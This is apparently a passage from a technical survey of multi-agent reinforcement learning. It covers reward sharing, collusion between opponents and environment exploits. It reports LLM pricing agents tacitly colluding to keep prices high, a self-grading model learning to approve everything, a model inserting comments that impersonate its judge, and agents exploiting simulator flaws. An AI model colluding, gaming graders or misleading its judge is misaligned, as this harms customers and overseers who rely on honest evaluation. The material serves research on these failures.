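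### Agents that learn to pay one another

Jiachen Yang and colleagues introduced LIO ("learning to incentivize others") in 2020. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a second network that decides how much reward to give the other agents for their actions. A LIO agent works out how these rewards will change what the recipients learn, whereas the gifting agents described earlier treat a gift as one more action and learn its value by trial and error.

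Consider an Escape Room with two agents, where one must pull a lever at a cost of 1 so that the other can leave and gain 10. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agents play, and the would-be leaver pays the other for pulling the lever.
2. The recipient updates its policy using its own reward plus the payment. Any payment above 1 makes pulling worthwhile.
3. The agents play again with the updated policy.
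4. The payer calculates how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's update, and through it the payer's own return. It adjusts its payments accordingly, with a penalty for paying too much.

The outer goal is selfish, since each agent sets the rewards it gives others to maximize its own return. It can still lead to cooperation, because the agent has a reason to reward others for helping it. If it chose its own reward instead, it would have no reason to make itself generous. Yang and colleagues found that LIO agents often divided the work almost optimally, including in Cleanup. The method needs a model of how the recipients learn, which is easy to supply in a simulator and harder to get when the agents have different owners.

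### Lowering the price of anarchy

D3C, which Ian Gemp and colleagues also introduced in 2020, adjusts how much weight each agent puts on the others' results. These adjustments are meant to lower the *price of anarchy*, which is the total loss when every agent plays its best response, divided by the lowest possible total loss. In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of contracts, two selfish players lose 4 in total when they could have lost only 2, so the price of anarchy is 2. It falls to 1 once each player shares more than a third of its reward.

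A gradient method cannot use this ratio directly, because the ratio stays at 2 between sharing nothing and sharing a third, so a small change in sharing appears to have no effect. Gemp and colleagues therefore derived a smooth upper bound on the ratio near the agents' current behaviour. Each agent starts out selfish, tries a small random change to its weights for a while, and estimates whether the bound rose or fell. It then moves its weights in the direction that lowers the bound, while a penalty discourages it from sharing more than necessary. The agents thus find the mix themselves during training, and the weights can differ for each pair of agents if the game requires it.

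The method improved results in a prisoner's dilemma, in several reinforcement-learning games and in a road network where an extra road makes everyone's journey longer. It requires agents to adjust their weights for the good of the group, since an agent that didn't could still benefit from the others' sharing.

### Random and uncertain social preferences

Bowen Baker of OpenAI dropped the outer loop altogether in 2020. At the start of each episode, Baker's method randomly chose how much each agent valued every other agent's reward, so that agent i trained on

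r_i = T_i1 ρ_1 + T_i2 ρ_2 + … + T_in ρ_n

with new weights T each time. Agents received only noisy information about these weights, and some received better information than others.

This uncertainty gives agents a reason to watch what others do. A partner that helps probably values the agent's reward and will keep helping, so it is worth keeping alive or close, while one that takes everything probably doesn't value the agent's reward. Agents trained this way learned to return help, to consider how others had treated third parties, and to form teams. The random preferences were used only for training, and these habits also produced better results in social dilemmas with the original individual rewards.

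OpenAI Five's designers had tried something similar when they drew τ at random for each game, and saw no benefit. But they told the agents the value of τ, and team-mates in Dota 2 already know who is on their side, so this short trial did not test Baker's idea.

### Adjusting the gradients

More recent methods leave the rewards alone and combine the updates that individual and team reward would produce. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, call theirs Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, or AgA. They work with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and move each policy against the direction

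ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_c ξ_c)

Here ξ_c is the gradient of the group's total loss, ξ contains the gradient of each agent's own loss, and H_c describes how ξ_c changes as the policies change.

Without the last term, this would be a linear reward mix. Each agent's own loss would have a weight of 1 + λ and every other agent's a weight of 1, giving an exchange rate of 1 + λ. The last term steers the policies towards or away from points where the group's gradient is zero. Such a point may be a good outcome or a bad one where learning stalls. AgA therefore chooses the sign of λ at each step so that the term attracts the policies to stable points and repels them from unstable ones. A negative λ also makes an agent's own loss count for less than another agent's.

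In a two-player example, agents following their individual gradients got stuck well short of the best total reward. Following the group's gradient led to the best total, but player 1's reward rose and fell sharply on the way. AgA reached the same total while keeping player 1's reward high throughout. Choosing the sign of λ in this way cut the number of steps by about 15%. Li and colleagues also report that AgA did better than earlier methods in Cleanup, Harvest and a StarCraft battle in which ten agents of different types have selfish rewards. That battle has 3.6 trillion combinations of actions at each step, compared with 1,024 in D3C's ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

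Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, object that AgA adds computation and does not ensure that agents benefit equally. Their method, FCGrad, checks whether the individual and group gradients conflict, meaning that a step along one would reduce the other's objective. It takes a weighted average of the gradients unless they conflict, in which case it favours the objective that is doing worse but removes the part of its gradient that would harm the other.

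Suppose an agent's policy has two parameters. The gradient of its own return is (1, 0) and the gradient of the group's average return is (−1, 2), so the two conflict. If the agent earns less than the average, FCGrad moves the policy along (0.8, 0.4), which raises the agent's own return and leaves the average unchanged. If it earns more, FCGrad moves the policy along (0, 2), which raises the average and leaves the agent's own return unchanged. In Cleanup, an agent that does all the cleaning would learn to pick more apples, while an apple picker that earns more than average would learn to clean if that did not reduce its own harvest.

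Kim and Sycara prove that, with small enough steps, neither objective falls, and that the gap between them closes if conflicts keep recurring. The proof that neither falls considers one agent's update at a time. If that agent's own return rises while the average stays level, the other agents must lose the same amount in total. The guarantee therefore does not ensure that every agent's return keeps rising when all of them learn at once. In tests on a coin game, Cleanup and Harvest, FCGrad achieved a higher total than the alternatives while keeping rewards fair. The tests counted only what agents earned in the game, so a cleaner that relied on gifts still counted as poor.

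### Reward programs written by language models

A language model can also act as the outer loop by writing the reward as computer code. Urgun and Gungor had GPT-6.1 Sol write programs with up to 12 terms, each of which could give the two agents different amounts of reward. They showed the model how agents trained on earlier programs had behaved, and it repeatedly revised the code. The best program was the one whose agents scored highest on the task itself.

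In one version, the model also received measurements of the incentives in each program, such as whether it rewarded a useless action or which agent got the credit for a joint success. These were the average scores over five new training runs:

| Reward | Overcooked, separated kitchen | Overcooked, two kitchens | Foraging (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Written by hand, with shared credit | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
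| Language model, one prompt per program | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Language model with tools and incentive measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The measurements helped most in the separated kitchen. The simulator's standard reward gave 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, even one that no customer had ordered. Agents trained on it delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them worthless, and 386 contained one onion instead of three. The language model first added penalties for bad soups, and the agents then scored nothing. They started to deliver proper soups only when the model also gave the agent supplying the ingredients a share of the credit. With five runs per reward, the lead over the hand-written reward could be due to chance (95% interval −8.8 to 50.3).

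### Cost, instability and legibility

Automatic search is easiest to justify when there are many weights. Trying every combination of five values for Capture the Flag's 13 events would take 1.2 billion training runs, whereas population-based training adjusted all the weights in one large run, with 30 learners and 1,920 matches in progress at a time. The language model's search took up to six ordinary training runs per task, plus the runs that tested the result. For a mix with one adjustable number, such as τ, training a few agents at fixed values may take less compute and be easier to interpret.

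Automatic search can also settle on the wrong mix. Jaderberg and colleagues note that population-based training is greedy, because it copies the agents that are currently winning. In OpenAI's comparison, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at first and then fell behind, so a greedy search might discard a higher τ before its advantage appeared. Ratings can also be misleading because they depend on the rest of the population. Liu and colleagues found three football teams that beat one another in a cycle, so which looked best depended on the other teams present. A search that keeps the highest score will also tend to pick lucky runs. The winning program in the separated kitchen scored 128.7 during the search but averaged 87.2 afterwards.

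A mix chosen by training may be hard to interpret. A designer who sets τ can calculate in advance how much an agent will give up for its team. After population-based training, each agent has its own weights, which changed throughout training. Wang and colleagues could interpret only some of the parameters in their reward network, even though it had just 14. LIIR's learned reward can change at every step and has no formula a person could check. Programs written by a language model are easier to inspect because each term has a name. In the winning program for the separated kitchen, putting an ingredient in the pot gives the cook a reward of 4.5 and the supplier 1.5, the same split as a team spirit of 0.5.

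## Collusion between opponents

Agents on opposite sides can also learn to cooperate if both gain by it. *Collusion* is cooperation at a third party's expense between agents that the designer meant to compete with or check one another. For example, two firms that should compete can both earn more if they both raise their prices, which leaves their customers worse off. Zero-sum rewards prevent two opposing agents from both gaining, but they don't always prevent members of two opposing teams from doing so.

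### Subtracting the enemy's reward

Only one team can win a Dota 2 match, but OpenAI Five's shaped rewards did not by themselves reflect that. If both teams avoided fights and killed creeps, all ten heroes would collect reward for gold and experience. OpenAI therefore subtracted the other team's average reward from each agent's, "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations", meaning situations in which both sides gain at once. With team spirit, the full formula is

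r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τ·mean(own team) − mean(enemy team)

The subtraction can come before or after the sharing, because sharing leaves each team's mean unchanged. If every hero on both teams gains x, each hero's signal changes by (1 − τ)x + τx − x = 0. The ten signals always add up to zero, so the two teams can never both gain in total. The rewards are zero-sum in that sense, as Berner and colleagues describe them.

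Individual heroes on opposite teams can still both gain. The calculation that follows is derived from the formula and is not OpenAI's. Suppose one hero and one enemy each gain x, perhaps by killing creeps in the same lane without attacking each other, and nobody else gains anything. Both teams' means rise by x/5. The hero's signal changes by

(1 − τ)x + τx/5 − x/5 = 0.8(1 − τ)x

and each of its four team-mates' signals changes by τx/5 − x/5, a loss of 0.2(1 − τ)x. The enemy hero and its team-mates get the same amounts.

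| τ | Gain to each of the two heroes | Loss to each team-mate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8x | 0.2x |
| 0.3 | 0.56x | 0.14x |
| 0.8 | 0.16x | 0.04x |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two heroes gain entirely at their team-mates' expense, and only τ = 1 removes that gain. The subtraction does little to discourage them, since it lowers each one's gain by only 0.2x. The original OpenAI Five started at τ = 0.3 and Rerun never went above 0.8, so both trained for some time with an incentive to collude.

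There is no known report of a truce between opposing heroes in OpenAI Five, and one would have been hard to keep. Each hero would have had to do better by leaving the other alone than by attacking, despite the large rewards for a kill. When everyone on a side gets the same reward and the other side gets the opposite, as in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, opponents cannot both gain from a truce.

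### A market with two firms

Owners of firms in a market want profit, so they have no reason to subtract a rival's profit from their own firm's training signal. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and its training signal is its own profit plus λ times its rival's.

Producing slightly more brings a firm the price P on each extra unit, but also lowers the price of everything both firms sell. If each firm produces q, the firm counts the loss on its own output in full and the loss on its rival's output with weight λ. It stops expanding when P = q + λq. Since P is also 1 − 2q, each firm produces 1/(3 + λ), and the price is

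P = (1 + λ)/(3 + λ)

The last column of the table shows the customers' surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay.

| λ | Equivalent τ | Price | Profit of each firm | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.385 | 0.118 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.429 | 0.122 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

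At λ = 1, the firms charge the price that a monopolist would. Every increase in λ raises the price, so there is no threshold as there is in the public goods game. At λ = 0.5, the firms get four fifths of the extra profit that full sharing would bring. Going from no sharing to full sharing raises the firms' combined profit by 0.028 and costs their customers 0.097. The first row shows the result of applying OpenAI's correction to two "teams" of one firm each. Each firm then trains on its profit minus its rival's, and the price falls to the cost of production, which is zero.

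The effect of sharing is very different if the firms choose prices and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Economists call this Bertrand competition; the first example was Cournot competition. Suppose both firms charge the same price and split the market. A firm that cuts its price very slightly takes the other half as well, so it gains almost what its rival loses. Undercutting therefore raises its signal at any λ below 1, as it does with no sharing. The incentive to undercut disappears only at τ = 1.

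### How individual reward can sustain high prices

These calculations cover a single round. Over many rounds, two firms that each care only about their own profit can hold the price up by threatening to retaliate. In the Cournot example with λ = 0, each firm earns 0.125 per round if each limits its output to 0.25. A firm that cheats by producing 0.375 earns 0.141 in that round. If its rival responds by returning permanently to competitive output, the cheat earns only 0.111 in each later round. Cheating therefore gains 0.016 once and loses 0.014 in every later round, so it pays only if the discount factor γ is below 0.53.

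*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning algorithms find such strategies by trial and error. Two Q-learning algorithms set prices for two competing products that were similar but not identical. Each earned reward only for its own profit, chose among 15 prices and could see both prices from the previous period. Each algorithm stored a value for every price it could choose after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, 3,375 values in all, and updated one per period.

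The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, with 1,000 runs of each, and average profit was between 70% and 90% for every combination. When one algorithm cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, then both gradually returned to their earlier prices.

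This pattern matters because high prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, whose algorithms produced less than the competitive quantity. Output fell even further below that level when the algorithms had no memory and gave no weight to future profit, even though such algorithms cannot reward or punish a rival. They may have failed to learn their best strategy. In Calvano and colleagues' own 2020 experiments, algorithms without memory set nearly competitive prices. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the profit measure from about 85% to 16%. Up to 12 points of that 16% could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. With the settings the researchers studied most closely, each algorithm played a best response to the other in half of the runs, and in the rest they were usually close to doing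 so.

### Objections to the pricing experiments

With moderate settings, the algorithms' learning took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would be eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulator first. But the algorithms' cooperation was specific to the partner they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

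The simulated market was also simpler than most real ones. The measure fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random, and it was 56% with four firms instead of two. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in a paper discussed below, add that rivals could easily exploit the algorithms in these early studies, so firms have little reason to adopt them.

Whether opponents collude also depends on the learning algorithm. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired each of seven standard algorithms with itself and with each of the others in a Bertrand market, where the firm with the lower price makes every sale. After ten million periods, prices had reached the competitive range in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, while two copies of UCB kept prices at 93% of the maximum. An algorithm that maximises long-run reward can learn to collude,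 but it may not. PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five, maximises long-run reward and still ended near competitive prices in five of its seven pairings.

Field evidence is harder to interpret. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins in local two-station markets rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with collusion between algorithms, but firms rarely disclose how their software works, so it is unclear whether these programs learned anything from each other.

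### Language models that set prices

The objection about training time largely does not apply to language models, because they can set prices without training on the market. Their instructions take the place of a reward. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues and told each to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. Each period, an agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

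Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 periods, and how far they rose depended on seemingly harmless wording in the instructions. When the instructions repeated the goal of long-run profit, total profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran each version 21 times and later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

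The researchers also tested whether fear of a price war helped keep prices up. They rewound runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. The effect is small, but it shows that the notes influenced the agents' prices.

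Bichler and colleagues found that the information given to agents can determine whether they keep prices high. In their Bertrand market, language models did so when they chose a new price every period and saw the full history, including their rival's prices. When they saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plan every 25 periods, prices fell to near the competitive level. Having the models answer with a set of probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, although results varied widely among the five runs of each version.

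The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents had full histories and could see the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival's behaviour, compared with 3–6% when they had only summaries and could not see those prices. An agent that sees only its own profits can learn that a high price failed, but it cannot easily tell that a rival undercut it, let alone punish the rival.

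In one run, a language model competed against a simple rule that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. From the third period on, the language model matched the rule's price exactly. The two split each period's sales, so the rule kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum in period 21. A stronger opponent, an algorithm that calculated the profit from every possible price, prevented this by staying just below the language model's price, and it took 71% of the total profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and prices fell.

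Differences between agents can also undermine high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which studies agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1, predicts that cooperation becomes harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. In the Cournot example, a firm with a γ of 0.5 would cheat no matter how patient its rival was.

Other experiments suggest that agents can collude without agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model firms sold several products in Cournot markets. Firms with persistent memory divided the products among themselves, again without communicating. Most studies involve only two firms, and collusion should be harder to maintain with more.

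### Whether collusion requires a shared reward

The pricing experiments show that opponents can collude without a shared reward. Each algorithm or language model pursued its own firm's profit, and many still reached high prices. To do so, they needed repeated encounters, a way to observe their rival and a reason to value future profit.

A shared reward is not sufficient for collusion either. In the Bertrand market, a firm that gives its rival's profit 90% of the weight it gives its own still gains by undercutting in any single round. Even when sharing makes cooperation worthwhile, agents have to learn to cooperate. Tampuu and colleagues' Pong players hardly lengthened their rallies at λ = 0.5, although an endless rally would have been best for both.

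Where sharing favours collusion, it also makes collusion much easier to sustain. In the Cournot market with λ = 0.5, restricting output raises each firm's signal in the same round, so the firms can sustain collusion without memory or threats. None of these pricing experiments varied the weight on the rival's profit, so they do not show how much a given amount of sharing would increase collusion among learning agents.

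Keeping opponents' rewards separate is therefore a weak safeguard. Zero-sum rewards are a stronger one because two opponents can't both gain by colluding, however long they play.

### When one model grades another

Developers increasingly train language models on grades from another model, because many tasks have no answer that a program can check. The grader's job is to find fault with the work of the model being trained, although the two aren't competing for a prize. If the grader passes bad work, it harms whoever relies on the grade.

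Suppose a grader and the model it grades both receive a reward of 1 when the grader approves an answer and 0 when it rejects one. The grader then gets more reward for approving an answer whether it is good or bad, so it learns to approve everything.

Rewarding the grader for accuracy helps only if that reward outweighs the grader's share of the writer's reward. Suppose the designer can check a fraction f of the verdicts and gives the grader 1 for each checked verdict that is correct, while the writer still gets 1 for a yes. The grader's expected reward for a bad answer is f if it rejects the answer and λ, the weight on the writer's reward, if it passes it. With checks on 20% of verdicts, the grader gets more by passing bad answers at any λ above 0.2, which for a pair means any τ above 0.33.

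Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, observed this kind of collapse in an experiment at the AI company Cohere. They trained a small language model to follow instructions such as including a keyword or staying within a length limit. The model graded its own answers against a checklist, and its reward was the share of items it marked as satisfied. They measured its progress separately with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check.

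The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". The model could increase its reward either by writing better answers or by grading its answers more leniently, and nothing in the reward favoured writing better answers.

Comparing with fixed graders helps isolate the cause. With a frozen copy of the initial model as the grader, the score was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%. The writer therefore did not improve with a poor grader, but its score did not collapse either. With the larger model GPT-OSS-120B as a fixed grader, the score rose to 84.0%, also after 200 steps.

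The researchers also stabilised the model that graded itself by training it on examples with known correct verdicts and on its own recent answers, and by penalising yes votes on answers that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The labelled examples train the grader to be accurate, and the penalty offsets its reward for leniency.

In this experiment, one network was both writer and grader, so training the writer could directly change the grader. With separate networks, the writer's updates would not change the grader. But if the grader also trained on its own grades, its updates would still push it towards answering yes.

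A separate reward for accuracy does not guarantee careful checking either. *PROVE* (2026) analyses a game in which an agent accepts or rejects another's work. Accepting earns +1 if the work is correct and −(1 + h) if it is not, where h is an extra penalty for harm. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is correct and +1 if it is not. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting it without any evidence has the higher expected reward when

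p > (2 + h)/(4 + h)

With no extra penalty, the agent should accept everything once more than half of the work is correct. If 90% is correct, the extra penalty h has to exceed 16 before rejecting unsupported work becomes the better choice. *PROVE* points out that such a large penalty makes the reward very noisy, because a few rare failures dominate it. The agent has no shared interest with its partner in this game, and it accepts bad work because its reward does not depend on whether it has looked at the evidence.

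The writer can also mislead a grader that has not become more lenient. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems using the model's own verdicts, without showing the judge the correct answers. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, but only 20% were correct. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and a panel of three judges that had to agree still passed 55% of them. This suggests the answers had become more convincing, because a change in one grader's standards would not have affected the others.

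### Giving the checker an opposing reward

Some developers make the checker an opponent instead. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests for them. The programming model received more reward when its program passed the tests, and the testing model received more when the program failed. They argue that a single model doing both jobs would write trivial tests if it could see the program, because it would also be rewarded for passing them. Their experiments do not test this claim, because the single model they used for comparison could not see the program when writing tests.

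A fully opposed reward would encourage impossible tests, so the researchers based half of the test writer's reward on validity. They ran each test on a program known to be correct, corrected any wrong expected answers and discarded tests that would not run. Before any past failures are on record, the test writer earns 0.5 for a set of valid tests that the program passes and 1 for a valid set that it fails completely. The resulting programmer models matched or beat models trained on human-written tests.

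An opponent can also help when there is no reference answer to run. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained alone against a language-model judge learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge and to claim that problems were flawed. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. Training in debate against an opponent reduced this behaviour. The judge still decides who wins, so the method relies on the opponent's criticism making errors easier for the judge to see.

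## Exploiting flaws in the environment during self-play

Giving two sides opposite rewards stops them from gaining together, but it also rewards each side for anything that beats the other, including using mistakes in the simulator. An *environment exploit* is a behaviour that earns reward through an unintended flaw in the simulator or the rules. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe several exploits they saw in a hide-and-seek game they built at OpenAI.

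### The rules of hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, nobody earns any reward and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Every seeker gets the opposite reward. Agents earn nothing for using boxes or ramps.

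This is a full team reward, in which each hider receives the lowest individual reward on its team and each seeker receives the highest on its team, rather than the sum or mean. Suppose a hider's individual reward is +1 when it is hidden and −1 when it is seen. If a seeker can see one of three hiders, all three get −1, although their mean individual reward is 0.33.

### Six stages of strategy

Each team's discoveries created a new problem for the other, and the agents' strategies went through six stages:

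| Stage | What the agents learned | Total episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers "surf" to the forts on boxes | about 380 million |
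| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later |

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last, because locking the ramps seemed to leave the seekers with no way in. Surfing appeared about 270 million episodes later. In a post about the project, OpenAI wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies. A short test run is therefore weak evidence that a simulator has no exploitable flaws.

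### How box surfing works

A locked ramp cannot move, but a seeker can still climb it. The seeker drags an unlocked box to the ramp, climbs up and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box beneath it, moves while holding on, and rides it to the hiders' fort, where it jumps in.

The flaw is that the simulator moves an agent by applying a force directly to it, whether or not it is standing on the ground. Grabbing the box ties the agent to it, so the force moves both. A person standing on a box could not travel this way, because pushing themselves forwards would push the box backwards with equal force.

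The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well as the ramps during the preparation phase. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more, so the third hider added little. Baker and colleagues interpret the increase as division of labour. But two hiders might lock more boxes than one without any coordination, so we cannot infer from these figures how much the shared reward contributed.

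This defence was incomplete. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking every box.

### Running away and removing the ramps

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes an exploit from earlier in the project. The first versions of the play area had no boundary, and hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. In response, the researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it.

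In the published version, an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives a reward of −10. Being hidden instead of seen raises a hider's reward by 2 per step, so one penalty cancels the benefit of five hidden steps.

Accounts differ on how common this exploit was. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders would always win this way. Packt's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents*, a 2019 news report, says that hiders learned to run away with a box "in rare cases" when there was no penalty. Both may be right if the hiders learned the trick in only a few training runs but always won once they had.

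Agents on both sides also found flaws involving ramps. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle to force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for leaving the play area or taking objects out of it, which would discourage the hiders' trick.

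### Trapping the seekers in the food game

A variant called the food-protection game led to an exploit that relied on the rules rather than on faulty physics. Three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers. Each pellet a seeker collected gave both seekers a reward of 3 and every hider a reward of -3. For the first 100 of 200 steps, only the hiders could move. For the last 60, the hiders had to stay still while the seekers could collect food.

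Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and shut them in with long boxes. Two hiders usually pushed while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box without blocking its team-mates' way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes to stop the seekers from escaping.

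The hiders' strategy satisfied the reward the designers had specified, because trapped seekers collect no food. The designers had not considered that hiders might move the seekers. Preventing this would have required changing the rules, such as by making seekers immovable until they can act.

A penalty for going near the walls did not prevent it. The researchers normally applied a penalty of 1 to the hiders after the preparation phase, to keep them near the food. They also tried two other versions:

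| Penalty for being near a wall | Training steps before the hiders learned to trap the seekers |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion |

When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed but did not change the main strategy. The incentive was large by comparison, because each hider would lose 150 if the seekers took all the food.

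### Which exploits self-play corrects

Self-play can train a team to counter an exploit only if the exploit hurts that team and a counter exists. Box surfing met both conditions. Locking the ramps should also stop seekers from using them to launch themselves, since the seekers must first bring a ramp to the wall.

The seekers could not counter hiders that ran away, because on an endless plane a seeker cannot catch a hider that has a head start and moves at the same speed. They also could not stop hiders from pushing a ramp through the wall during the preparation phase, or from pushing the seekers into a corner in the food game, because in both cases the seekers could not yet move. More training does not help a team that has no useful action available, so the designer has to change the environment or the reward.

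The flaw remains in the simulator even when agents learn to counter it. Hiders that lock every box prevent surfing in that match, but they spend much of their preparation time defending against something that could not happen in a real room. A designer who wants to teach skills that are useful outside the simulator still has a reason to fix the physics.

When the opponent does not learn, there is no corrective pressure. Dharna and colleagues report an example from StarCraft II battles in which trained teams fight the game's built-in AI. In early experiments, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the learning system controlled them. The built-in AI then took over their units and fought competently on their behalf. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight until they looked at the behaviour. They then changed the boundary rules to prevent the exploit.

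The agents in that case trained without shaped rewards, so rewarding only the real objective does not rule out environment exploits. Shaped rewards caused a different problem in the same battles. Agents received a reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which recharge over time. They learned to leave weakened enemies alive until the shields had recharged, then attack the shields again.

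Suppose a unit has 50 health points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns 1. Destroying the unit at once earns 100, while letting its shield recharge three times first earns 250. Opponents that were also learning from this kind of reward could gain too, because they would survive longer and could damage the agents' shields in return. Self-play might therefore strengthen the behaviour. Subtracting the other side's reward, as in OpenAI Five, would remove the gain if both sides did equal damage.

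### A penalty for reaching level 25

Mistakes in the reward can also survive self-play because both sides share them. In June 2018, OpenAI reported finding a bug in OpenAI Five that gave a large negative reward when a hero reached level 25. Heroes get stronger as they gain experience and rise in level, so the bug punished agents for making progress.

The system had beaten amateur teams with this and other bugs in place. OpenAI compared it with a version that had several of the bugs fixed, including rare crashes during training, and concluded that "it's possible to beat good humans while still hiding serious bugs". Because OpenAI fixed the bugs together, the comparison does not show how much harm the level-25 penalty did on its own.

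This mistake could matter even if no agent exploited it. An agent trained on the faulty reward has an incentive to stay below level 25 even when advancing would help it win. Its opponents in self-play are current or past copies with the same incentive, so they are unlikely to expose this weakness. A team trained on the correct reward might have exposed it. Human opponents could have too, but only in matches long enough for level 25 to matter.

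Changing team spirit would not have fixed the bug either, because sharing rewards spreads an individual penalty over the team without reducing the total. Even at τ = 1, a hero would have had reason to avoid level 25 unless the benefit to the whole team exceeded the penalty.

Average reward is a poor way to detect such problems in zero-sum self-play, because one side's gains cancel the other's losses. Baker and colleagues tracked how far agents moved objects and how many they locked. Fort building was clear from these measures, but surfing only slightly increased box movement. Finding an exploit may therefore require people to watch the matches, as it did in StarCraft.

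### What sharing reward does to an exploit

An agent can exploit flaws in its environment without team-mates. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, a single agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, even though it didn't finish the race. The mix of individual and team reward can still affect which exploits a team learns, because it determines which agents are rewarded for them.

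Suppose one of three seekers surfs into a fort and sees a hider, while the other two see nothing. Before that, no seeker could see a hider. If a seeker's individual reward is +1 for seeing a hider and −1 otherwise, the seekers' rewards per step rise by:

| Reward | Gain to the surfer | Gain to each other seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 2 | 0 |
| Mean of the team's individual rewards (τ = 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
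| Hide-and-seek's team reward | 2 | 2 |

Under team reward, every member therefore benefits from one member's exploit, but surfing is no more attractive to the surfer. If rewards are averaged across the team, the surfer gains only a third as much as under individual reward. Under hide-and-seek's rule, the other seekers also have less reason to learn to surf, because they already get the full benefit, whereas under individual reward each would have to find a hider itself.

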